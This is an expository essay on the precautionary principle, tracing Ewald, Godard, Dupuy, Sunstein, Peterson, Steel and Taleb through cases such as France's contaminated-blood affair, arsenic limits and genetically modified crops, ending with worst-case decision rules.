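Aradau and van Munster, who study international relations, also dispute Beck's account of what governments do. Beck wrote in 2002 that the hidden issue was "how to feign control over the uncontrollable". Aradau and van Munster reply that officials do more than pretend when statistics fail. They profile travelers, expand surveillance, gather intelligence and plan for disasters, and these techniques have real effects whether or not anyone can calculate the danger.

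They accept that terrorism strains insurers' methods. Drawing on François Ewald, the French historian of insurance, they argue that governments have added precautionary thinking to these older methods. This thinking treats any level of risk as unacceptable, plans for the worst case, shifts the burden of proof and gives special weight to irreversible damage. They think it helps to explain policies as different as preemptive war and the detention of suspects without trial. A theory that groups pollution, financial crises and terrorism together as incalculable risks cannot explain why governments respond to them so differently.

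Beck's defenders can answer that he expected much of this. He said in the lecture that society insists on control more than ever when it faces dangers it cannot control, and that states were restricting civil liberties without averting terrorism. A government may also collect a lot of information about suspects and still have no idea how likely the next attack is. So the existence of these techniques does not refute Beck's claim about ignorance.

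But it does matter for judging the policies. From 2001 to 2005, Britain held foreign terrorism suspects without trial. The detention may have done little to make terrorism more predictable, but it harmed the prisoners, and calling it feigned control leaves out that harm.

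## Ewald on precaution as a duty to suppose the worst

Aradau and van Munster took their account of precautionary thinking from François Ewald, who had studied how France came to treat accidents as a matter for insurance. His essay on precaution appeared in English as *The Return of the Crafty Genius* (1999) and then as *The return of Descartes's malicious demon* (2002). In it he describes three ways of dealing with harm. Under the newest, decision-makers are expected to take dangers seriously before science has established them.

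### Three ways of dealing with harm

For much of the nineteenth century, a French worker who lost a hand could get compensation only by proving that someone else was at fault. *Le principe de précaution*, a study that draws on Ewald, explains the thinking behind this rule. People who failed to understand nature or their society had made a mistake, and a mistake was close to a fault. Prudent people were supposed to look ahead and protect themselves, for instance by saving or buying insurance.

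Factory accidents made this hard to believe. Suppose that 1,000 people work in a mill and about five of them lose a finger every year. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation when the number hardly changes even though the victims do. The injuries are a regular result of running the mill. In 1898, France made employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault, at fixed rates below full damages. The economist Olivier Godard (1997), in *L'ambivalence de la précaution*, quotes Ewald's earlier book on the welfare state, which treats this law as a new social contract that made society a vast insurance scheme against the risks its own development creates.

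But insurance pays for accidents without necessarily preventing them, and a pension does not satisfy a widow who thinks her husband's death at work should have been prevented. In *The worry of uncertainty*, an interview in Politique Internationale, Ewald recalls that mining disasters in the 1970s led people to question a system that "tolerated" such deaths.

| Way of dealing with harm | What counts as a harm | Who bears it | What knowledge it assumes |
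|---|---|---|---|
| Individual responsibility | A misfortune that a prudent person could have foreseen | The victim, unless someone else was at fault | Ordinary people can foresee the results of what they do |
| Solidarity | An accident that happens at a steady rate | Everyone who pays into a common fund | Statistics show how often accidents happen, and experts know how to reduce them |
| Safety | Serious, irreversible damage that money cannot repair | Ideally nobody, but people blame whoever failed to prevent it | Science is incomplete, so a suspicion may be enough |

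Beck thought that society had entered a new age because insurance no longer worked. Ewald expects precaution to remain a kind of insurance, though in a new form. Older ways of dealing with harm survive alongside it. A careless driver is still at fault, and compulsory insurance still pays the victim.

### Prevention and precaution

Prevention addresses an established danger, while precaution addresses one that people only suspect. A city that replaces its lead pipes is practicing prevention. If it stops using a new pipe coating because two small studies have linked the coating to kidney disease, it is taking a precaution. Godard describes the basic idea of precaution as being that it is legitimate to act before anyone is certain what causes the harm or how bad it would be.

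This distinction differs slightly from Knight's. A danger can be well established even when nobody knows its probability, as with a terrorist attack on a stadium. An official may also be able to roughly estimate the probability of a mere suspicion being true, such as a 10 percent chance that the coating is harmful.

French officials usually say that prevention deals with "proven" risks and precaution with "potential" ones. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2010), in *Faut-il critiquer le principe de précaution ?*, finds this confused. Before someone throws a die, a six is only potential, but the risk of a six is well established. He thinks the officials meant "hypothetical". But there is no limit to the hypotheses that nobody has disproved. Dupuy's examples include that mobile phones cause pancreatic cancer and that God is a bloodthirsty tiger. With so many hypotheses, institutions are tempted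 to demand scientific confirmation that a risk exists before they act, which turns precaution back into prevention.

### The demon

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes looked for something he could not doubt. He imagined a powerful demon devoted to deceiving him, and he set aside every belief the demon might have planted, including that he had a body. He still could not doubt that he existed, because the demon could not deceive someone who did not exist.

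Ewald's instruction for practical decisions, which Arnoldussen quotes in *Precautionary Logic and a Policy of Moderation*, is to act as if the demon had "slipped into the folds of an apparently innocent enterprise". An official consulting a toxicologist about the pipe coating would ask what dose causes disease if she were thinking about prevention, but what the toxicologist cannot rule out if she were thinking about precaution. Ewald writes that people now consult science "less for the knowledge it offers than for the doubt it insinuates".

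Spelled out, the duty seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. Some harms are so serious and irreversible that compensation is no remedy.
2. At any given time, there are some such harms that scientists do not know about.
3. So even if no study has found any harm in an activity, it may not be safe.
4. Anyone who is about to act should therefore look for the worst harm that the activity could conceal.
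5. She should then decide as if that harm were real.

The first three steps support the fourth fairly well. Looking for hidden harm takes time and research money, but people can do it and still go ahead. The fifth does not follow, and it has the same problem as Cheney's rule, because the official's own precautions could also carry a hidden risk of disaster.

Descartes would not have taken the fifth step. He wrote in the *Meditations* that he could safely carry his distrust to extremes because he was concerned only with knowledge, not with action. He gave nearly the opposite advice for practical life in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he compared people who must act in doubt to travelers lost in a forest. The travelers should walk in as straight a line as they can, even if they chose the direction by chance, rather than wander or stand still.

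Another objection, from Arnoldussen, is that people who reason this way assume humanity has become more vulnerable. To show this, they would have to weigh the new dangers of technology against the natural dangers it has reduced, and he doubts that anyone could easily do so. The objection is less serious for the fourth step, since a robust society also has reason to look for hidden dangers.

### Responsibility and the contaminated-blood affair

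Someone accused of causing harm can often answer that she did not know, but this answer is much weaker if she had a duty to look for unknown dangers. The lawyer Gilles Martin concludes that judges may come to fault people who failed to take a precautionary approach when in doubt, as well as those who ignored a known or foreseeable risk. Marceau Long quotes him on this in the preface to Godard's *Le principe de précaution dans la conduite des affaires humaines* (1997), the collection in which Ewald's essay first appeared. Ewald holds that responsibility itself comes to reflect the new notion of precaution. Taken to its limit, this would mean blaming people for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

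The standard French illustration is the contaminated-blood affair. People with hemophilia need clotting products, which manufacturers in the early 1980s made from the pooled blood of thousands of donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch with HIV. Heating the products inactivated the virus, but French suppliers kept distributing unheated ones until October 1985. More than 1,000 hemophiliacs caught HIV.

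The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had to decide in 1993 when officials should have acted. Its legal adviser argued that there are two stages between ignorance and certainty. In the first, clues accumulate, and in the second, practical experience confirms the hypothesis even though scientists cannot fully explain why it is true. He thought knowledge about HIV and heating had reached the second stage by October 1984. The court, with Long presiding, held the state liable for infections from unheated products between 22 November 1984 and 20 October 1985.

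An official could have reached that conclusion without imagining a demon. If in November 1984 she saw only a 10 percent chance that unheated products would infect 1,000 people and that heating would prevent it, she should still have expected heating to prevent 100 infections, ample reason to insist on it. Supposing the worst might even have confused her, because some doctors feared that heating would alter the clotting proteins and make patients' bodies reject them, and a hemophiliac whose treatment fails can bleed to death.

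The worst conduct came after the danger was clear. In May 1985, managers at the national transfusion center recognized that nearly all their batches carried the virus but kept supplying them. In 1992, a court sentenced the center's director, Michel Garretta, to four years in prison. The managers had ignored a known danger, which would also have been a fault in the nineteenth century.

The courts came closer to liability for unknowable risks in 1995. In three rulings on blood products that suppliers could not heat, the Conseil d'État made transfusion centers pay infected patients even if the centers had done nothing wrong. The rulings did not blame anyone, and the court's adviser had argued that presuming a fault would add only a "useless" moral censure. Since 1998, French law has usually excused a manufacturer if the science of the time could not have revealed a defect in its product, but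 not if the product came from the human body. Like the 1995 rulings, this rule is about who pays, so it is closer to the accident law of 1898 than to a duty to suppose the worst.

In criminal law, Parliament moved away from blaming people for what they could not have known. A 1996 law required judges to consider whether an official accused of negligence had taken normal care, given her powers, her means and the difficulty of her job. The public was less forgiving. Georgina Dufoix, a former social affairs minister, said in 1991 that she felt responsible but not guilty, and the phrase became notorious. A special court acquitted her in 1999. Ewald's account therefore fits what many French people wanted better than what the judges did.

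Long was worried that precaution could leave victims worse off. Under no-fault rules, victims need only show what caused their injury. If judges returned to a fault standard, now broadened to include a lack of precaution, victims might again have to prove that somebody had behaved badly.

### Whether Ewald recommends precaution

Because Ewald wrote the demon passage as an instruction, readers can easily take it for his own advice, but most of his other remarks sound more like a historian's. In his summary of the essay, he says that the new attitude reveals a "deeply disturbed" relationship with science, which does not sound like praise. Baker, in *Liability and Insurance after September 11*, reads him as explaining that precaution became popular because the insurance state had failed to protect people from harm.

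In the Politique Internationale interview, Ewald describes the "precautionary" thinker, without speaking as one himself, as someone for whom the greatest danger is to trust calculations of risk. He says that thinking the unthinkable is "hardly easy", but adds that there are many "black swans", extreme events that nobody expected. He speaks much more favorably of the older system of solidarity. He calls the idea of risk an advance of the human spirit because it made so many institutions possible, and he rejects the view that loving risk is a virtue.

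When the French version of the essay came out in 1997, Ewald was also director of public affairs at the French insurers' federation. Insurers have a stake in whether courts will hold their customers liable for unforeseeable harm. This suggests why he was watching the courts, though it does not count against his historical account.

On balance, Ewald seems to be describing a duty that he saw others accepting, with some sympathy for their doubts. If so, evidence about courts and public opinion can confirm or refute his description, but it cannot show that officials ought to suppose the worst, since a society may adopt a bad rule. Defending the rule requires another argument, such as Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity.

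### Godard on proportionate measures

Godard noticed that legal texts use the word "precaution" for quite different duties. In a 1987 declaration, the governments around the North Sea said that precaution "may require" controls on dangerous substances. In 1990, they promised to take measures against potentially harmful effects, apparently without exception. A 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required reasonable grounds for concern. The French environmental law of 1995 was milder still, stating that a lack of certainty should not delay "effective and proportionate" measures at an economically acceptable cost.

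Godard thinks precaution should mean early, proportionate measures that officials revise as they learn more. He distinguishes this from what he calls the rule of abstention, which forbids an activity that might do serious harm. If the rule demands proof of safety, the maker of the pipe coating can never satisfy it, because no number of studies can prove a product harmless. A city that followed Godard could stop using the coating in new schools, pay for a larger study and reconsider in two years. Iddri, a French policy institute, credits him with showing that the principle need not make people timid or stifle enterprise if its use has clear limits.

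His best example is mad cow disease. British animal feed producers saved energy by heating the feed to a lower temperature, and Godard blames this change for spreading the disease through the national herd. At the time, nobody knew of a way the disease could pass to humans. Keeping the old temperature would have been a cheap precaution and would have saved an enormous amount of money.

But it is unclear what a measure should be proportionate to. Officials can't calculate the expected loss without the probability they lack, and if they use the largest possible loss, they are again supposing the worst. Godard's approach works best when a precaution costs so little that even a weak suspicion justifies it, or when a rough range is enough to choose a measure. Revising a measure later also helps only if the damage appears while people can still reverse it. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades,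 so governments that waited for clear damage to the ozone layer could not undo it quickly.

### Dupuy on knowing without believing

Dupuy disagrees with both of them about what has gone wrong. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe what they know. His 2010 article describes the problem as people's inability to think through and imagine the consequences of what they do. He says the "original sin" of the precautionary principle was to treat missing knowledge as the reason for a new kind of prudence, when the reason was the enormity of the stakes.

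The contaminated-blood affair supports him better than it supports Ewald, since the managers in 1985 had the information and failed to act on it. CFCs are a counterexample because nobody suspected their danger at first, so persuading people to believe what they already knew would not have helped.

Dupuy uses a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot to explain how intelligent people can fail to expect a disaster. A sailor sets out in thick fog across a body of water that could be a pond, a lake or an ocean. The lengths of possible crossings follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which the average of all crossings longer than a given length is a fixed multiple of that length. If the multiple is 2, the sailor should expect 10 more days at sea after 10 days without seeing land, and 100 more after 100 days. He therefore expects the longest remaining voyage just before he sees the shore.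 Dupuy thinks investors in a financial bubble are in the same position. The longer prices rise, the more reason they have to expect a further rise, and the more the crash surprises them.

He concludes that the more reason people have for optimism, the more they should be on their guard, because the end is probably near. The parable does not support this last claim. With a multiple of 2, the chance that a crossing lasts longer than x days falls in proportion to 1/x², so the chance of reaching the shore on the next day is about 17 percent after 10 days but about 2 percent after 100. If a bubble that has lasted ten times as long does ten times as much harm when it bursts, the expected loss for the next day is about the same in both cases. Investors should therefore stay as careful as they were at the beginning, but they have no reason to think the crash is close.

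Dupuy's remedy, which he calls enlightened catastrophism, is to imagine that the disaster has already happened and look back at what led to it. Like Clarke's advice about worst cases, this is limited because a vivid story can make a false alarm as believable as a true one. In 1998, France suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools because of a suspected link with multiple sclerosis, which most later studies did not find. A teenager paralyzed by a vaccine is easier to picture than the liver cancers the vaccine would prevent decades later.

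### What the French Charter requires

France gave precaution constitutional force in 2005, when Parliament added a Charter for the Environment to the Constitution. Article 5 applies when damage to the environment is uncertain given current scientific knowledge but could be serious and irreversible. Public authorities must then have the risk assessed and adopt provisional and proportionate measures to prevent the damage.

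This is very close to Godard's view. "Provisional" means that officials should revise a measure as they learn more, and "proportionate" rules out a ban on everything that might be dangerous. Article 5 does not require anyone to suppose the worst or promise zero risk. It imposes a duty only on public authorities, whereas Article 3, on prevention, applies to every person. A company that failed to imagine an unknown danger has therefore not violated Article 5.

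Ewald's description fits Article 5 of the Charter in two respects. The article requires officials to act rather than just permitting them to, and the duty depends on what could happen, with no minimum probability. The Charter also drops the 1995 law's reference to an acceptable cost, though it would be hard to judge whether a measure is proportionate without considering its cost. Article 5 doesn't support Dupuy's position, because it starts from uncertain knowledge, which he regards as the original mistake. He called the process that produced it a caricature of democracy.

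Critics think the article's effect has been worse than its wording. Institut Sapiens' *Notre si cher principe de précaution* (2018) argues that precaution was originally meant to favor action over giving things up, but that in France it has encouraged hostility to science.

The Conseil d'État has read the article more moderately than that. In 2013, it considered a high-voltage power line that opponents linked to childhood leukemia. The judges found the hypothesis plausible enough to require precautions, although nobody had shown that such lines cause the disease. But they let the project go ahead because the planners had routed the line away from most homes, arranged to monitor its magnetic field and offered to buy the houses closest to it.

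## The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection to it

France's Charter contains one of many versions of the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) counted at least twenty mutually incompatible definitions. He objects to the more demanding ones, which he thinks forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

### Three texts

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against them. Governments can still refuse to act for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much for what it achieves.

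In January 1998, 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a more demanding text at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) organized the meeting. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships "are not fully established scientifically". The harm does not have to be serious or irreversible, and the text does not mention cost. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. However, a precaution need not be a ban, and people must consider the full range of alternatives.

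The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines under which officials may invoke the principle once scientists have identified a potentially dangerous effect and evaluated it as fully as they can, but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials should take account of a minority scientific view if its supporters are credible. They must then decide what level of risk is acceptable, which the Commission calls a political responsibility. They may ban a product, fund research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, and they must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. This is close to Godard's reading of precaution, although the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations.

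| Text | Threat | Evidence | Response | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures, with no limit on cost | On the proponent of the activity |
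| European Commission, 2000 | Effects on health or the environment that exceed the chosen level of risk | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, which officials review as science develops | Decided case by case |

Under a weak version of the principle, people do not need proof of harm before they act to prevent it. Under a strong version, they must act against any possible harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, unless someone shows that the activity is safe. The Rio text is a weak version, and the Wingspread text is much closer to the strong one. The Commission's guidelines are mostly weak, but European law already applied something like a strong version to drugs, pesticides and food additives. Companies cannot sell these products until they have done the research to show that the products are safe.

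In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle. He thinks regulators, like people who buy smoke alarms, should not wait for proof of harm before acting. He criticizes only the strong version, which he limits to risks that are at least minimally plausible. His quotation from the Wingspread statement omits the word "fully", which makes the statement look slightly more extreme than it is.

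### The paralysis objection

Sunstein developed his objection further in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). Step by step, it runs:

1. A strong principle forbids any course of action that might plausibly harm health, safety or the environment, unless someone shows that it is safe.
2. Regulating an activity is a course of action, and so is leaving it alone.
3. Leaving a suspect activity alone might cause the harm that people suspect.
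4. Regulating it might also cause harm, because people may lose its benefits, turn to a dangerous substitute or become poorer.
5. In most real cases, nobody can show that either course is safe.
6. So in most real cases, a strong principle forbids both courses, along with everything in between.

Drug approval illustrates the loss of benefits. Long trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients may die while waiting for effective ones. Nuclear power illustrates the problem of substitutes, since a country that bans it will probably burn more coal.

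Sunstein's most detailed example is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, more than 100 people a year might die under the old limit. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives.

That cost might itself kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, and one of the most careful studies puts the figure at $15 million. The arsenic rule might therefore cause between about 4 and 29 deaths a year, or about 13 using the $15 million estimate. Officials also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells, which often contain a lot of arsenic. A strong precautionary principle forbids both the old limit, which might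 kill 100 people a year, and the new one, which might kill 29.

An official who compares the two limits can make more progress. If the estimate of one death for every $15 million is right, the rule saves lives on balance as long as it prevents more than 13 deaths a year. She still has to judge whether it will prevent that many. The government adopted the limit of 10 in 2001.

The estimates of deaths from regulatory spending are the weakest part of the example. Sick people earn less, so some of the link between poverty and ill health must come from illness causing poverty, and Sunstein does not endorse any of the figures. His argument does not depend on them, because the wells and the coal plants are enough to show that a precaution can be dangerous.

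A defender of strong precaution might do better to reject the second premise. The Wingspread statement is about activities and their proponents, which could mean factories and pesticides but not the laws that restrain them. The principle would then give clear guidance to restrain the factory. But the defender would have to explain why a death from a vaccine matters more than a death from the lack of one. Some philosophers hold that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent it. This view would help the defender with the vaccine but not with the arsenic rule, because if the rule leads a family to use a contaminated well, the government has helped cause their illness.

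### Why the principle seems to give guidance

If strong precaution forbids everything, it is puzzling that so many people find it useful. Sunstein thinks they notice only some of the risks, and he gives five reasons:

- People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Plane crashes are memorable, so they cause more public concern than heat waves do.
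- They think about how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability. When snipers were shooting people around Washington in October 2002, residents took many precautions, and some of these, such as driving farther, probably put them in more danger.
- They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. A new drug's side effects count as losses, while the lives it could save are only gains that nobody has had yet.
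- They believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference.
- They look at one problem at a time and neglect the side effects of solving it.

This could explain why people fear one risk more than another, but it cannot show that they fear the wrong one. Someone may worry about climate change only because she has seen dramatic pictures of floods, yet climate change may still be the greater danger. Sunstein also accepts that some biases work against precaution. Officials tend to ignore harms that will appear only after they leave office, and many people are too optimistic about their own safety. A crude rule favoring caution might correct for these biases. But he replies that officials may be just as likely to overlook the people a precaution would hurt, such as poor farmers who would benefit from a new crop.

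### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, offered mathematical proofs that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for decisions with possibly fatal outcomes. "Fatal" here just means bad enough to call for precaution. His more general proof, as the philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets it out, shows that nobody can satisfy four conditions at once:

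- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, choose the other, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
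- Total order: preferences cover every pair of acts and never run in a circle.

The conflict is mainly between the first two conditions. Suppose a pesticide has a 2 percent chance of killing 1,000 people a year. Spraying less would cut the chance to 1 percent but make a good harvest less likely. The Archimedean condition implies that a trade of this kind can be exactly even, in which case the farm minister should be indifferent between the two plans. But if 2 percent is "sufficiently more likely" than 1 percent, the precaution condition requires her to prefer the safer plan, however much of the harvest she gives up. Peterson finds the other three conditions reasonable and therefore rejects precaution.

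Boyer-Kassem replies that the Archimedean condition contradicts the view, held by believers in precaution, that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. Jonas thought this about human extinction. Peterson introduced the condition for this proof, so it is less established than dominance or total order, which decision theorists have long accepted.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's condition for precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking and there are two ways to repair it. One has a 10 percent chance of killing the repair crew in an explosion. The other could kill them in any of eight separate accidents, each with a 4 percent chance. Peterson's condition compares 10 percent with 4 percent and favors the second repair, even though it has a 32 percent chance of killing the crew. No believer in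 precaution would accept this. But Peterson could change the condition to compare total chances, and it would still conflict with the Archimedean condition.

Finally, the proof assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes. Nobody could do this for CFCs, and many writers think precaution matters most in such cases.

The two philosophers exchanged further replies. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* has since extended Peterson's results to cases in which probabilities are missing or values cannot be compared. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* contains further results and a fair account of what they can prove. Someone who regards the conditions as requirements of rationality will think the results refute the principle, while someone who believes in the principle will give up one of the conditions. But without the Archimedean condition, the farm minister would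 have to sacrifice any amount of food, short of a famine that was itself fatal, for each worthwhile reduction in the chance of disaster.

### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks Sunstein's objection defeats only a principle that is not properly specified. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he argues that a usable version must state how bad a harm has to be, how much evidence of it people need, and what they should do about it. Under one version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe.

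Steel also requires a precaution to be proportional, which means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to choose, among the consistent precautions, one with lower costs and fewer side effects.

In the case of climate change, scientists understand how greenhouse gases could cause a catastrophe, so the principle calls for restrictions on emissions. Shutting down every power station and tractor next month would fail the consistency test because it would cause a famine. A gradually rising carbon tax would cost money, but it passes because there is no plausible mechanism by which it would cause a catastrophe. Sunstein is right that both the tax and unrestricted emissions carry some risk, but only the risk from unrestricted emissions meets the threshold.

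In the arsenic case, the result depends on where the official sets that threshold:

| Worst case that triggers the principle | Old limit (might kill 100 a year) | New limit (might kill 29 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 deaths a year | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 50 deaths a year | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 200 deaths a year | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the middle threshold yields a decision. A critic will say that the official can pick the threshold that gives the answer she already wanted. The official can meet this criticism by setting the threshold in advance and using it for other pollutants too, but it will then sometimes forbid everything or nothing.

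Steel therefore concedes that a principle without thresholds is paralyzing, and that the general idea of precaution cannot provide them. His reply works best when one danger is far worse than anything the precaution could cause. In those cases it is a good answer to Sunstein, who conceded in 2002 that people could sensibly rework the principle to give improbable catastrophes careful attention. Sunstein later defended a narrower principle for catastrophes.

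### Taleb on ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) keep a strong principle but reserve it for ruin, by which they mean a total loss from which a whole system cannot recover, such as human extinction. When an activity risks ruin, they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it and demand near-certainty that it is safe. Where harm stays local, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

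They single out ruin because nobody gets a second chance after it. If an activity has a chance p of causing ruin each time, and the times are independent, the chance of ruin after n times is

P(ruin) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a society takes a 0.1 percent chance of ruin 1,000 times, the probability of ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Each gamble looks reasonable by itself, but a society that keeps accepting them will almost certainly be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

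The arithmetic is correct, and it is a serious objection to approving risks one at a time. But it does not justify treating ruin as inevitable when a risk is taken only once. A society that takes one gamble with a 0.1 percent chance of ruin and then stops has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving. Even a society that never stops can be fairly safe if it makes each gamble less dangerous than the last. If the chance of ruin starts at 0.1 percent and halves each time, the total chance never reaches 0.2 percent. The calculation supports limiting the total risk people take over time, which would still allow some gambles.

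Taleb and colleagues' second argument is that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying any chance of ruin by infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this makes the expected harm infinite for both a one-in-a-million chance of ruin and a 50 percent chance, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the smaller one. If every option has some chance of ruin, an official who reasons this way can't choose between them, just as she couldn't under Jonas's rule.

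They reply that most actions have practically no chance of causing ruin. Crossing the road can kill a pedestrian, but the accident does not spread to anyone else. Trillions of small variations have also occurred in nature over more than 3 billion years, and life has survived. They use the same record to answer Sunstein's complaint about faith in nature, arguing that it counts as evidence even if nature is not benevolent.

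The record is good evidence about ordinary actions, but only survivors can examine it, a problem Tegmark and Bostrom also noticed in the collider arguments. It also provides little evidence about anything that has never occurred in nature, including some of the technologies that could prevent ruin.

Some precautions against ruin could themselves cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues suggest removing the source of the danger instead of adding a new intervention, because interventions have unforeseeable side effects. This is sensible advice about pollution, but it doesn't help against a natural pandemic or an asteroid, where people have no source to remove and have to intervene.

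They confine the principle to ruin, which excludes nearly all of Sunstein's examples. Neither arsenic in drinking water nor a slow drug approval can ruin the world. They explicitly exclude vaccines, and they would apply the principle to nuclear power only if countries used it on a very large scale. This largely avoids the paralysis objection, but the principle then covers far fewer cases, and applying it correctly depends on identifying which activities could cause ruin.

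### Genetically modified crops

Sunstein and Taleb both use genetically modified crops as an example but reach opposite conclusions. Sunstein points out that some people fear the crops will do serious ecological harm, while others expect them to provide cheaper and healthier food, especially in poor countries. If either side might be right, a strong version of the principle forbids both growing the crops and banning them. He adds that European farmers have used precaution as an excuse to keep out American competitors. The Commission's guidelines were partly meant to prevent such disguised protectionism.

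Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops fall "squarely" under their principle. They argue that the modified plants can breed with wild ones and that nobody can then separate them. Farmers also plant a few varieties over enormous areas, so a mistake could affect the world's food supply all at once. Traditional breeders worked slowly, and a harmful variety usually died out locally before it spread, but varieties made in a laboratory don't go through this long test.

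They call the threat of famine without modified crops a red herring and compare using it to argue for the crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad policy and note that the United States was turning more than 40 percent of its corn into ethanol, enough to feed about 670 million people. They say governments could fortify other foods with vitamin A instead of using golden rice, which scientists modified to supply it.

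That reply does not fully answer Sunstein. Governments could have ended hunger by other means, but many have not, and a policy they never adopted does not help a child who lacks vitamin A. A fair comparison is between allowing the crop and what governments will probably do if they ban it. Taleb and colleagues can still say that no number of such children could justify risking everyone, but that argument holds only if the crops could cause ruin.

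Evidence since 2014 makes that look less likely, though it has not removed every concern. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a research review by the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that foods from the crops on the market were less safe than other foods, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did find that evolved resistance in weeds and insects had become a major problem for farmers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (2014), by the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, combined 147 studies and found that the crops had, on average, raised yields by 22 percent and cut the use of chemical pesticides by 37 percent. Sunstein's claim that a ban would have drawbacks is therefore well supported.

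Taleb and colleagues anticipated the argument that genetically modified crops have proved safe so far. They replied that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the gun is empty. They are right that survival alone proves little. If the crops had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin each year, the world would still have had a 97 percent chance of surviving the 30 years since farmers first planted them widely.

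But scientists have more evidence than the lack of a catastrophe so far. They have tested genetically modified foods, compared disease rates in countries that eat them and countries that mostly do not, and followed modified genes into wild plants. Nobody has found a way for these crops to cause a catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues describe how a modified gene might spread, but not how that would destroy humanity or the living world. Their historical example is the Irish potato famine, which killed about a million people after a disease attacked genetically similar potatoes. Those potatoes came from conventional breeding, so the famine is an argument against planting too few varieties of any crop, modified or not.

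Ahteensuu (2007), a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, distinguishes rejecting the principle from denying that it applies to a particular case. The evidence on modified crops supports only the claim that the principle does not apply to them. Someone could accept Taleb's rule about ruin and conclude that it does not cover herbicide-resistant soybeans. The same person might worry more about a gene drive, a modification that an organism passes on to nearly all of its offspring, so that a small release could alter an entire wild species. That danger comes from a mechanism scientists can describe, rather than from the organism being new or unnatural.

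Courts have not always drawn this distinction. The Philippines approved golden rice for farmers in 2021. In 2024, an appeals court revoked the permit and stopped commercial planting, citing the lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

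## When choosing by the worst case is justified

Taleb's rule about ruin avoids the paralysis objection mainly because it applies to so few cases. Maximin, a more general rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, which requires no probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald brought it into decision theory in the 1940s, and other theorists soon proposed alternatives that also require no probability estimates.

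### Four rules and one table

An official can allow a new technology, allow it with safeguards or ban it. She cannot say how likely it is to go well, to have middling results or to cause a catastrophe, but she can score how good or bad each result would be, on a scale where losing 100 is ten times as bad as losing 10.

| Option | Goes well | Middling | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 40 | −1,000 |
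| Allow with safeguards | 70 | 30 | −100 |
| Ban | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the last column, the technology would cause a catastrophe if nobody restrained it. Safeguards would contain most of the damage, and a ban would prevent it. The ban costs 10 in every column because she has to enforce it.

If she uses maximin, she compares the worst results (−1,000, −100 and −10) and bans the technology. If she uses maximax, a rule for optimists, she compares the best results (100, 70 and −10) and allows it.

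She could also treat the three columns as equally likely, because she has no reason to think any one of them is more likely. Philosophers call this the principle of insufficient reason. The average score is then about −287 for allowing, 0 for safeguards and −10 for the ban, so she would choose safeguards.

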